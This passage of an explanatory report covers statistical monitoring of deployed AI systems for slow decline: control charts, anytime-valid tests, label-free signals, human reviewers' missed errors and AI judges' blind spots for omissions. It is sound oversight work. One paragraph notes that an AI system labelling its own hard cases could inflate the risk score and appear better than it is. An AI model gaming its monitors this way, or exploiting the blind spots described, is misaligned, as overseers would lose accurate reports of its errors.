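In the steady rise, the expected count in week 26 is 4.3, and the average of the previous eight weeks is about 3.8. Three standard deviations above 3.8 is 9.6, so the chart would signal only at ten or more errors. The chance of that is 1.3%, compared with 43% for the fixed limit of five. Each week looks normal next to the weeks before it, even though the error rate has more than tripled since the start.

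Steiner and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier scheme for heart surgery that kept updating its estimate of acceptable performance. They write that updating helps if the first estimate was poor, but that small, gradual changes may go undetected.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault: it flags every lasting change, including improvements and deliberate changes by the organisation. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated AI agents that learn from their surroundings. Fixed baselines flagged legitimate learning, while adaptive baselines missed an agent that changed its behaviour slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid this trade-off.

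A workable compromise is to keep the baseline fixed until a named person reads a fresh sample and decides, for a stated reason, to reset it. The old baseline should stay on the chart, because several small resets can hide a large decline.

### When the work itself changes

A fixed baseline also needs adjusting when the mix of cases changes. Suppose one question in ten concerns more than one order, and these questions account for 108 of the 200 errors missed each week at the start. If their share rises to three in ten in December, missed errors rise to about 396 a week, although the system handles both kinds of question as well as before. The sample would then contain an average of 2.4 errors a week, and the CUSUM would signal after about nine weeks.

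The remedy is to calculate the expected number of errors for each week's actual mix and set the allowance from that. In the example, k is about twice the expected count, so a week with 2.4 expected errors gets an allowance of about 4.8. It makes sense to keep both the adjusted chart, which shows whether the system itself has got worse, and the unadjusted chart, which shows whether customers are getting more wrong answers.

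Steiner and colleagues devised an adjustment of this kind for surgery, where the differences between cases are extreme. They had records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre from 1992 to 1998, with 461 deaths within 30 days. Using the first two years, they predicted each patient's risk of death from a standard score that takes in age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors. The predictions ran from 2.5% to 86%. In a chart that looks for a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with predicted risk p adds

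ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a death, and −ln(1 + p) after survival

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk therefore adds 0.67, while survival subtracts only 0.02. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

Two signals on the unadjusted charts disappeared after the adjustment. The first, in early 1995, suggested that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well, because they lost only 2.5% of their patients. But they had been given the easier cases, and when an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and it went on the senior surgeon's record. The second, by the end of 1994, suggested that an experienced surgeon was doing unusually badly.

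Adjustment creates a loophole, though. Steiner and colleagues point out that a surgeon who helps set the risk score can inflate it, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. The same could happen if the AI system that writes the replies also labels which questions are hard. The labels should come from something the system doesn't control, such as the number of orders in the customer's account.

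### Bristol and Shipman

After two British scandals, statisticians asked how early such charts could have detected the excess deaths. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients over more than two decades, and a public inquiry counted 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a test closely related to the CUSUM to the Bristol and Shipman records. On the Bristol data, which covered operations on babies from 1984 to 1995, the test could have signalled after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman, it could have signalled in 1985 or not until 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison.

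People tend to remember the earlier date, the end of 1985. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) note in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that this was 13 years before Shipman's arrest and just before the death of the 65th confirmed victim, so about 150 of the 215 died afterwards. They also stress that the detection was only theoretical, because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients. The 12-year gap between the two possible dates shows how much the date of detection depends on the baseline.

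A later trial better shows what monitoring would involve. Researchers at Imperial College London charted patient death rates for 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999, and 12 doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold. A high share of deaths in care homes probably explained the other 11. The chart would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer, but according to a witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into baby deaths at an English hospital, it would have drawn attention to his patients' death rates about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

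England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If 12 in 1,009 is typical, monitoring them all for seven years would have produced roughly 320 signals, most with innocent explanations. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend investigating each signal cautiously, in several stages. They also describe ways to set thresholds for thousands of charts at once by estimating what share of the signals will be false.

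False alarms become more frequent if a company draws separate charts for each product, language and model version instead of a single chart. With 20 charts, each set to give a false alarm once in 233 weeks on average, the company will get one about every 12 weeks. Separate charts are still useful because a fault that affects one language may not show in the overall average.

These analyses are retrospective, and their designers knew where to look. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* used less notorious data and had a more ordinary result. It analyzed records of 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts from 2002 to 2007 and got six alerts for hospitals with high death rates, compared with five in the state's own public reports.

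### The trouble with looking every week

An ordinary significance test is designed for one look at the data. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and someone runs a separate test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks is 1 − 0.95^26, or 74%. Pooling all the data so far before each test makes this chance grow more slowly but doesn't stop it from growing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to show how repeated checking raises the chance of error. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it met that rate when they checked it once. When they recalculated it with each new batch of data, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10% and kept growing. The standard correction, which divides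 the 10% among all the checks, made the bounds so wide that they detected much less.

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often people look. One way to build such a test is as a betting game. Someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets each week that the error rate has risen. After a week with x errors in the sample, the stake becomes

stake × 2^x × e^(−1.22)

A week without errors shrinks the stake to 29% of its value, and each error doubles the result, so one error multiplies the stake by 0.59, two by 1.18, three by 2.4 and four by 4.7. If the expected number of errors a week is 1.22 or less, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the game doesn't favour the gambler. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that in such a game the chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the original stake is at most one in 20. An alarm set at 20 times the stake therefore has at most a 5%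 chance of ever going off falsely, even if someone checks it every day.

In the invented series, the stake rises from about 16 after week 13 to 38 after week 14, so the alarm comes in the same week as the CUSUM's, partly by luck. If the system had first run well for a year, the stake would typically have shrunk to a few billionths and taken many months to recover. The CUSUM avoids this because it never falls below zero, but it lacks the lifetime guarantee. An organisation can also limit the problem by starting a new betting game every quarter, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

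### Following the error rate of a deployed model

The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose works for any measure of error with a fixed range, such as 1 for a wrong reply and 0 for a correct one. An organisation first chooses how large an increase it will tolerate. It then

1. reads a sample from a period when the system worked well, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate then;
2. reads new outputs as they come in, and after each batch calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began;
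3. raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whether the change is sudden or gradual.

The tolerance keeps the test from raising an alarm over harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and gave them to a model trained on clean ones. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently make the model much less accurate. Shifting the digits sideways did, although people would hardly notice the shift, and the test raised an alarm.

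Step 2 is the weak point for a slow decline because the average includes all the good weeks. At week 26 of the running example, the current missed-error rate is 1.43%, but the average since the start is 0.94%. If monitoring had begun a year before the decline, the average would be only 0.58%. Restarting the test at intervals helps with this problem too.

The method also needs people to read outputs, which is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, supplement a small number of human labels with many labels from another model. The estimate is the error rate based on the model's labels for outputs that people haven't read, plus a correction equal to the average difference between human and model labels on outputs that have both. The correction keeps the model's bias out of the estimate,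 though a poor model makes the estimate less precise.

The test used a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 model labels at each step. From step 200, the questions included some that the model couldn't answer, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Human labels alone triggered the alarm at around step 530, and adding model labels brought this forward to around step 500. With GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model tested, the alarm came at about step 450. That was still about 170 steps after the error rate passed the limit, even with a generous false-alarm allowance of 25%.

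Much of the other recent work on language models consists of proposals. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should treat a deployed model as a process to monitor, and ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a given answer is good. An alarm might lead to recalibrating the system, auditing it or suspending one feature, and earlier accuracy guarantees may have to be rebuilt. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest running a CUSUM on how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge in random audits, though a rise in disagreement could come from a change in the judge as well as in the system it grades. Neither paper tests its idea on a live system.

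### Signals that need no reader

Software can track what customers ask about, how long the replies are, how confident the model seems and how many people complain, all without anyone deciding whether a reply is correct. These measures take little effort to collect, cover all 50,000 replies and update within minutes. Their usefulness for detecting a decline depends on how closely they follow the error rate.

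Simple measurements of outputs are good at catching technical faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of verified public AI incidents as silent, and points out that a system can answer every request on time while its answers are systematically wrong for some users. It recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. A count of unexpected characters would have caught the stray Thai words in Claude's answers in 2025.

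Changes in the incoming work are less informative, because a model may handle new kinds of question well. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) similarly notes that changes in a model's predictions can be seen without labels but don't establish that performance has dropped. The measure itself can also drift. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) runs a CUSUM on a statistic that needs no labels, with a baseline set on the system in use. Its guarantees weaken if the noise estimate behind that statistic shifts after the baseline is set, and the paper's simulations don't include such a shift.

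Results for using a model's confidence to predict answer quality are mixed. A language model is in a sense unsure when its probabilities are spread over many possible next words. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, trained a simple classifier on patterns in this spread to predict the quality of answers to different categories of user request. For several models, the predictions followed an AI judge's scores closely, with correlations of up to 0.91, and identified the worst categories almost perfectly. For other models they didn't, so an organisation would have to check the method on its own model first. The study also measured quality by the judge's scores, and an AI judge can miss errors.

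*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns of a conversation to 8% in turns 81 to 100. Over the same stretch, a stability score that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A consistency score did fall, but slowly and mostly after accuracy had already dropped, and it rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. None of the study's early-warning tests passed. The decline happened within single conversations, not over months, but it shows that a model can become more stable while becoming less accurate.

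A more ambitious approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) track the share of cases in which the predicted error is high and raise an alarm when that share grows. Their error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but they picked out between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases on four public datasets. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the predictor doesn't start to overestimate errors more often than it did in testing, which nobody can verify without labels. The guarantee does not cover missed declines, and if the errors are of a kind the predictor has never seen, the share of high predictions may not change.

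This happens in the running example. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the replies that promise 30 days for returns are as long as the correct ones. The model writes them with full confidence because it has only the old policy. Complaints arrive weeks later. A chart of any of these measures could stay flat for most of the 26 weeks, but someone who reads 300 random replies a week would see the mistake repeatedly.

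Even unsystematic reading can outperform many automatic checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system with 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, all of which kept passing during most of its silent failures. The most productive detector was a person who looked at the product as a user would, and the team made this a weekly half-hour session in which nobody was allowed to write code. This is one team's experience with one system, and the sessions produce no error rate to plot. But they take so little time that an organisation can run them alongside the weekly sample.

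## How many errors do human reviewers of a sample miss?

People who recheck work that a colleague has already passed can overlook most of the errors, but the sample sizes and chart limits given so far are correct only if reviewers notice every error in the sample. The best evidence of missed errors comes from cervical smear screening, where laboratories have rechecked negative results for decades.

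A technologist examines each smear under a microscope for abnormal cells that could develop into cancer. Suspicious smears go to a pathologist. US federal regulations (eCFR) require laboratories to reread at least 10% of the cases that technologists call negative. Laboratories must choose the cases at random, include some from patients at higher risk, and finish rereading before they report the results.

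CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, a report from the US public health agency, gives the formula for a laboratory's false-negative rate:

FN / (FN + TP)

TP is the number of abnormal smears found in the first screening, and FN is the number found only on rereading. If a laboratory finds 20 abnormal smears among 1,000 and then 5 more when it rereads the other 980, its false-negative rate is 5/25, or 20%, and its sensitivity is 80%.

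This is correct only if the second reader finds everything that the first one missed. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, tested this in a trial of 25,124 slides. At the lowest threshold for calling a smear abnormal, ordinary rescreening found 11 of about 41 missed cases, or 27%. At the next threshold, for more definite changes, it found none. The numbers were small, and the Wilson interval for the 27% runs from 16% to 42%, but even at 42% the second reader would have overlooked more than half of the missed cases.

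A laboratory that misses errors when it rereads its negative smears will overestimate its sensitivity. Suppose it receives 100 abnormal smears and catches 80. If it rereads all its negatives and finds 6 of the 20 it missed, it will report a sensitivity of 80/86, or 93%. If it finds none, it will report 100%. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, note that most US laboratories reported sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies found a sensitivity of around 80%.

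One likely reason is that the abnormal smears left among the negatives are the difficult ones. They may contain only a few abnormal cells, or blood may hide those cells, so a second trained person can miss the abnormality too.

### A quick look before the full one

Some laboratories in Canada and Britain have used rapid prescreening, in which the extra look comes before the full screening instead of after it. Over 16 months, Renshaw, Brimo and Auger used it on 51,792 routine smears at McGill University Health Center in Montreal.

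1. One technologist looks at each smear for 45 to 90 seconds and records "review" or "negative" on a separate sheet, without marking the slide.
2. A different technologist, who doesn't know that verdict, screens the smear in full.
3. A pathologist examines every smear that either of them picked out and decides whether it is abnormal.

Because the quick look covers all the smears, the laboratory can test it on the abnormal ones that full screening catches. Suppose there are 100 abnormal smears and full screening catches 80. The quick look catches 60% of every kind: 48 of those 80, and 12 of the 20 that full screening misses. The laboratory then knows of 92 abnormal smears, and calculates

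- the apparent false-negative rate of full screening: 12/92 = 13%
- the sensitivity of the quick look: 60/92 = 65%
- the correction factor: 100/65 = 1.53
- the corrected false-negative rate: 13% × 1.53 = 20%

The corrected rate is the true rate. The 92s cancel, leaving 12/60, which is the share of the items the quick look found that full screening missed.

The method assumes that the quick look catches difficult smears as often as easy ones. If it caught only 4 of the 20 smears that full screening missed, the corrected rate would be 4/52, or 8%, and the laboratory would still overestimate its sensitivity at 92%.

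At McGill, the corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. Individual technologists ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that range is probably due to chance, because one technologist handled only 281 smears, about nine of which would have been abnormal. Still, a patient's chance of having an abnormal smear detected could depend heavily on which technologist reads it, even if the laboratory's average is high.

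### What a count of finds can tell

Renshaw and colleagues tested whether a manager could assess reviewers simply by counting the problems each one reports. They compared each technologist's sensitivity with the share of smears that person called abnormal. In the first period, when the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, the correlation was 0.83 (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). In the second period, when sensitivity was 88%, the correlation fell to 0.28. Among 11 technologists with a combined sensitivity of 95%, it was −0.03.

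The researchers' explanation is that frequent misses visibly lower the count, while the effect of occasional misses is hidden by other differences, such as how readily a person calls a borderline smear abnormal. The −0.03 exaggerates the effect, however, because they had selected those 11 people to reach 95%. Removing the weaker performers left little variation in sensitivity for the count to reflect. The groups were also small, and the 95% intervals for 0.83 and 0.28 overlap.

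A very low count is therefore a good reason to look at a reviewer's work, if all reviewers get a similar mix of cases. In McGill's first period, a cut-off of 2.3% abnormal smears correctly separated all the technologists below 85% sensitivity from the rest. But a normal count doesn't prove that a reviewer is good, and a normal number of flags doesn't prove that a rule is good. McGill's patients also had a fairly stable rate of disease, whereas in the running example the number of errors doubles and there are still 1,000 flags.

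### A tenth slowly or everything quickly

Britain chose a different method from the United States. *Technological advances* (Castanon, 2020) describes how laboratories in Wales gave every negative smear a rapid second look. The programme's advisers preferred this to rereading 10% of negative smears at normal speed. Studies had suggested that the rapid review was at least as good at preventing false negatives.

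In *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (2008), Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues tried both on 3,067 negative smears at a public laboratory in São Paulo.

| | Quick look at all | Full review of about a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Smears reread | 3,067 | 370 |
| Abnormal smears found | 77 | 22 |
| Share of reread smears | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| High-grade lesions found | 5 | 4 |

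Utagawa and colleagues concluded that the quick look was better and the 10% review inefficient. That is right if the aim is to help as many of these women as possible, but the 10% review was better for estimating how many abnormal smears remain. Scaling up the 22 abnormal smears it found to all 3,067 smears gives about 180, so the quick look probably missed more than half of what a full review of all the smears would have found.

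The company faces the same choice with the customer replies. It could read a tenth of the approved replies at two minutes each or skim all 49,000 at 12 seconds each, and either would take 163 hours. At week 26, the tenth would contain 70 errors, and a reader who notices half of them would find 35. Skimming would find more if it caught over 5% of the 700 errors in the full set, but the company couldn't estimate that total from the skim without knowing what share of errors the skimmers miss.

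### Correcting for a reader who finds half the errors

If the company knows how good its reader is, it can correct the estimate. Let p be the true missed-error rate, Se the reader's sensitivity and Sp the reader's specificity, the share of correct replies that the reader passes as correct. The reader will mark as wrong a share of the sample equal to

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the real errors that the reader notices, and the second is false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction that the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

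p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For a reader who finds half the errors and never raises a false alarm, the corrected rate is q divided by 0.5. At week 26, a sample of 733 replies contains about 10 errors, and the reader finds 5. Without the correction, the estimate is 334 missed errors a week. The correction doubles it to 668, close to the true 700. It also doubles the width of the 95% interval, which runs from about 220 to 1,550.

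Every other calculation for the sample changes in the same way. To have a 95% chance of finding an error at the start, this reader needs 1,467 replies instead of 733. If the reader finds nothing wrong in 300 replies, the missed-error rate could still be as high as 2%, rather than 1%.

False alarms can do more damage than oversights when errors are rare. Suppose the reader also marks 1% of correct replies as wrong.

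| | Start | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| True missed-error rate | 0.41% | 1.43% |
| Marked wrong, no false alarms | 0.20% | 0.71% |
| Marked wrong, 1% false alarms | 1.20% | 1.70% |

When reviewers raise false alarms, the uncorrected rate rises by less than half, although the true rate has more than tripled. The formula still gives the true rates on average, but in a sample of 733 it can easily give a negative rate at the start. *Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* (1974) warned that projecting from retested negatives works only if one can ignore false positives. The simplest remedy is for a second person to check every reply that the first has marked wrong, which here means about a dozen replies. McGill's pathologists did the same with the smears.

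A trend chart can still be useful when the reviewer misses some errors, as long as the share missed stays the same. But if a reviewer's sensitivity fell from 80% to 23% over the 26 weeks, the reported error rate would stay flat while the true number of missed errors rose from 200 to 700.

### Seeded errors

One way to measure a reviewer's sensitivity is to put known errors among the ordinary items and count how many the reviewer catches. According to Castanon, at least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid review this way, using slides known to be positive.

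Airports routinely test security officers with fake threats. Software projects an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the officer notices it, and gives feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before screening again. At the airport they studied, officers caught 88% of the projected images.

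This hit rate may not apply to real threats, because some of the fake images look fake. When 51 officers rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% looked wrong or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still works, since the other two-thirds looked realistic. But detecting planted items and detecting real ones can be very different skills. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners.

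The company could seed its sample with real errors from the past, with the names and order numbers changed. It would need many of them, because a small number gives a wide range. If the reader catches 10 of 20 seeded errors, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the corrected figure for week 26 could be from about 460 to 1,230 missed errors, even before allowing for chance in the sample itself. If the reader catches 50 of 100, the range for sensitivity narrows to 40% to 60%. The company can spread the 100 errors over several weeks by adding a few to each weekly sample. It also has to make sure that no seeded reply reaches a customer.

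### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) showed this with radiologists at a hospital's screening service. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the service's normal workload, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in one session, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

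The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they believed the patients were real. The result also fits laboratory work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

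At the start of the running example, only 0.4% of approved replies contain an error, so a reader might go through 250 before finding one. Seeded errors could also help by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten had a T. Adding 50 displays with a known T helped the students find more of the other Ts. In a further experiment, students searched for either a T or an O, and they improved mainly at finding whichever letter the researchers had planted more often.

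That is a serious limitation for AI outputs. A reader who keeps seeing seeded spelling mistakes may get better at noticing them but no better at noticing a wrong returns period. Results from the seeded errors would then overstate how well the reader notices new kinds of error, and the seeded errors would also draw attention away from the new ones. It helps to vary the kinds of seeded error and include some that nobody has yet seen in the flagged queue.

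### Hiding the AI's verdict

A reader who knows the AI system's conclusion tends to agree with it. In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

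| Experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures show that experience gives only partial protection. They don't predict error rates in a real clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a product wrong this often might soon lose a radiologist's trust.

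For approved replies, the most relevant AI mistake is finding nothing wrong when there is an error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study in which mistakes of this kind cut radiologists' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers.

Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the AI judge's verdict from auditors. Removing the score isn't enough if the reader knows that every reply in the pile was approved. The company could shuffle 300 approved replies into the 1,000 flagged ones and remove all the labels. Staff have to read the flagged replies anyway, so this adds no work beyond reading the sample. About 23% of the replies in the mixed pile would contain errors, compared with 0.4% of the approved replies alone. The higher rate should make readers more alert, although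 most of the errors they see would still be of familiar kinds.

Knowing how a case ended can bias a reviewer toward seeing too many errors. US laboratories that find a serious abnormality must reexamine the patient's negative smears from the previous five years, and a reviewer who knows the diagnosis may see warning signs that nobody could reasonably have spotted. A Polish audit, *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, addressed this by mixing 374 suspected false negatives with 866 other slides before three experts examined them. A company that investigates AI replies after complaints could likewise mix them with other replies before review.

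### When experts disagree

All these measures of sensitivity depend on what someone decides to count as an error. In one study in CDC's *False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, reviewers reread 3,477 negative smears and found that 0.4% were false negatives if only definite lesions counted, and 2.4% if borderline cells counted too.

Experts can also apply the same definition differently. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists used the same guidelines to judge which flags from an AI auditor mattered. Their agreement was only slight to fair, and the AI auditor's apparent accuracy depended on which urologist the researchers treated as correct.

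Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest handling factual questions and matters of judgment separately. Whether a note keeps the instruction to seek emergency care is a factual question, so if two reviewers disagree, one is wrong and a third person can settle it. Good clinicians may differ on whether a note is complete enough, and the report should record their disagreement. In the customer replies, the returns period is a question of fact and the tone of an apology is a matter of judgment. If the company counts both in one error rate, a new reader with stricter views on tone could make the system appear to get worse.

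### From smears to replies

There is less direct evidence on people who check AI text, and most of it concerns doctors who edit drafts. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is easier to stay alert for errors that common than for errors in one reply out of 250. The same review notes that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

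*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is too few to estimate a detection rate. The drafts also had six omissions, but when the physicians wrote the notes themselves, they left out the same items 58% of the time.

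In both smear screening and the review of approved replies, people check many similar items that rarely contain errors and have already passed one check. But a technologist searches thousands of cells for a few abnormal ones, whereas a reviewer can read the few paragraphs of a reply in full. With the customer's order and the current policy alongside, a reviewer may well find more than 30% of the errors. A lesion missed in one smear can also be found in a later one, but the customer gets only one reply. CDC calculates that a laboratory with a false-negative rate of 25% would miss a lesion in three yearly smears in a row only 1.6% of the time, if the misses were independent.

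The most important difference is that AI errors often share a cause. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that the reader has the same chance of noticing every error, but a reader who hasn't heard about the new returns policy will miss all 500 replies that get it wrong. This reader might still notice all 200 older errors and score 100% on seeded errors of the same kinds. The corrected estimate would then be 200 missed errors both at the start and at week 26. A second reader who had missed the same announcement would agree. Readers therefore need an up-to-date list of policy changes, and should check each reply against it instead of judging whether it sounds right.

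## Can AI judges do the checking?

An AI judge can score every approved output, but people still have to read a random sample, because judges miss some kinds of error almost every time.

AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) puts the price of one verdict from a strong judge at about $0.0016 for an item of some 600 tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, a judge could score all 49,000 approved replies for about $76 a week, whereas people would need about 1,630 hours to read them. Sampling can seem pointless when a judge can check every reply.

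### The case for judges

Abridge, whose software drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients, runs AI judges on live notes to guard against drift. The company says it first checks the judges against clinicians' annotations, and that the judges then score thousands of notes a day. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* reports hundreds of thousands of encounters a week, so the judges probably score only some of the notes. The company also tracks star ratings and clinicians' edits. Its overview doesn't report how many errors the judges miss.

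Some of the criteria can come from users. *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025), a project by Abridge and the University of Chicago, used data from more than 21,000 encounters to turn clinicians' feedback into checklists for AI judges. Such a checklist reflects what clinicians care about, but it can include only problems that somebody noticed.

AI judges are also fairly consistent. They normally score each reply separately, so a long run of correct replies doesn't affect the next verdict, though it may affect a tired human reader's. They sometimes find errors that people miss. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI judges in healthcare, describes one that flagged drugs wrongly included in answers about asthma after human reviewers had overlooked them.

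*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports one of the better results. At two Mayo Clinic sites, physicians and an LLM judge classified 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant answered patients' questions about their procedures. The judge agreed with the physicians on 93.1% of the exchanges. The published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the assistant's answers were wrong. The judge apparently caught 90.2% of the wrong answers and rejected 5.4% of the correct ones.

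Suppose a judge did equally well on the approved replies. At the start it would catch 180 of the 200 missed errors and wrongly flag about 2,640 correct replies. Staff would have to read about 16 replies for each error they found, compared with 245 in a random sample. But reading all the flagged replies would take 94 hours a week, nearly three times as long as reviewing the existing queue.

The count of marked replies would also be a poor warning of decline. By week 26 it would have risen by only 15%, from about 2,820 to 3,240, while missed errors would have more than tripled. The count rises so little because most of the marks are false alarms, and their number hardly changes.

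### How 90% agreement can hide every error

Reports on AI judges often state how often the judge agrees with experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues use a made-up example to show why this figure isn't enough. A judge and clinicians each decide whether each of 100 notes is safe, and they disagree on ten notes in both columns below.

| | Unsafe notes common | Unsafe notes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, judge rejects | 45 | 0 |
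| Unsafe, judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, judge rejects | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, judge passes | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |

When unsafe notes are rare, a judge can agree with clinicians on 90 safe notes and still miss every unsafe one. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance, exposes the problem. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

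κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Chance agreement is 50% in the left-hand column, so kappa is 0.8. It is 90.5% in the right-hand column, so kappa is slightly below zero.

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a real example of this, the evaluation of a decision-support system for children's doctors. The judges agreed with physicians when both used a graded safety scale. With a pass-or-fail prompt, however, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, so their sensitivity was at most 11%. The judges may have ranked the answers sensibly but set the pass mark far too low. If so, a team could fix the problem by using human-labelled cases to set the mark, but it would need enough unsafe cases.

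AI judges' performance also varies by criterion. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, a judge's agreement with physicians was substantial on safety and correctness but weak on whether answers followed the guidelines. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 of which involved no validation by human experts.

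### Errors that leave nothing to read

AI judges are much better at noticing a false statement than an omission. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* with 495 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had one note that matched the consultation transcript and a copy of it with one flaw. The copy left out a fact, such as an allergy, in 293 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202.

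The researchers built eight judges by combining three choices: whether to check only that the note's contents were true or also that it was complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to ask once or eight times. They counted how often each judge scored the flawed copy below the good note, with half credit for ties, so that guessing would give 50%. The judges' results ranged from 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and from 50% to 63% for missing facts.

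In practice the task is harder, because the judges have no good copy to compare with. Two of the judges that checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes that were missing a fact, but they also flagged 32% of the good ones. Rewording the instruction, asking more often and using software to search for a better prompt mostly made the judges stricter or more lenient, but not usefully better at telling the two kinds of note apart.

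According to Fox and colleagues, a judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text to compare. So in one method, they had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note and grade their importance. A judge then checked the note for each fact in turn, and the software flagged the note if a critical one was absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and flagged 2.7% of the good ones. A single long prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check them, with plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and flagged 6.2% of the good ones.

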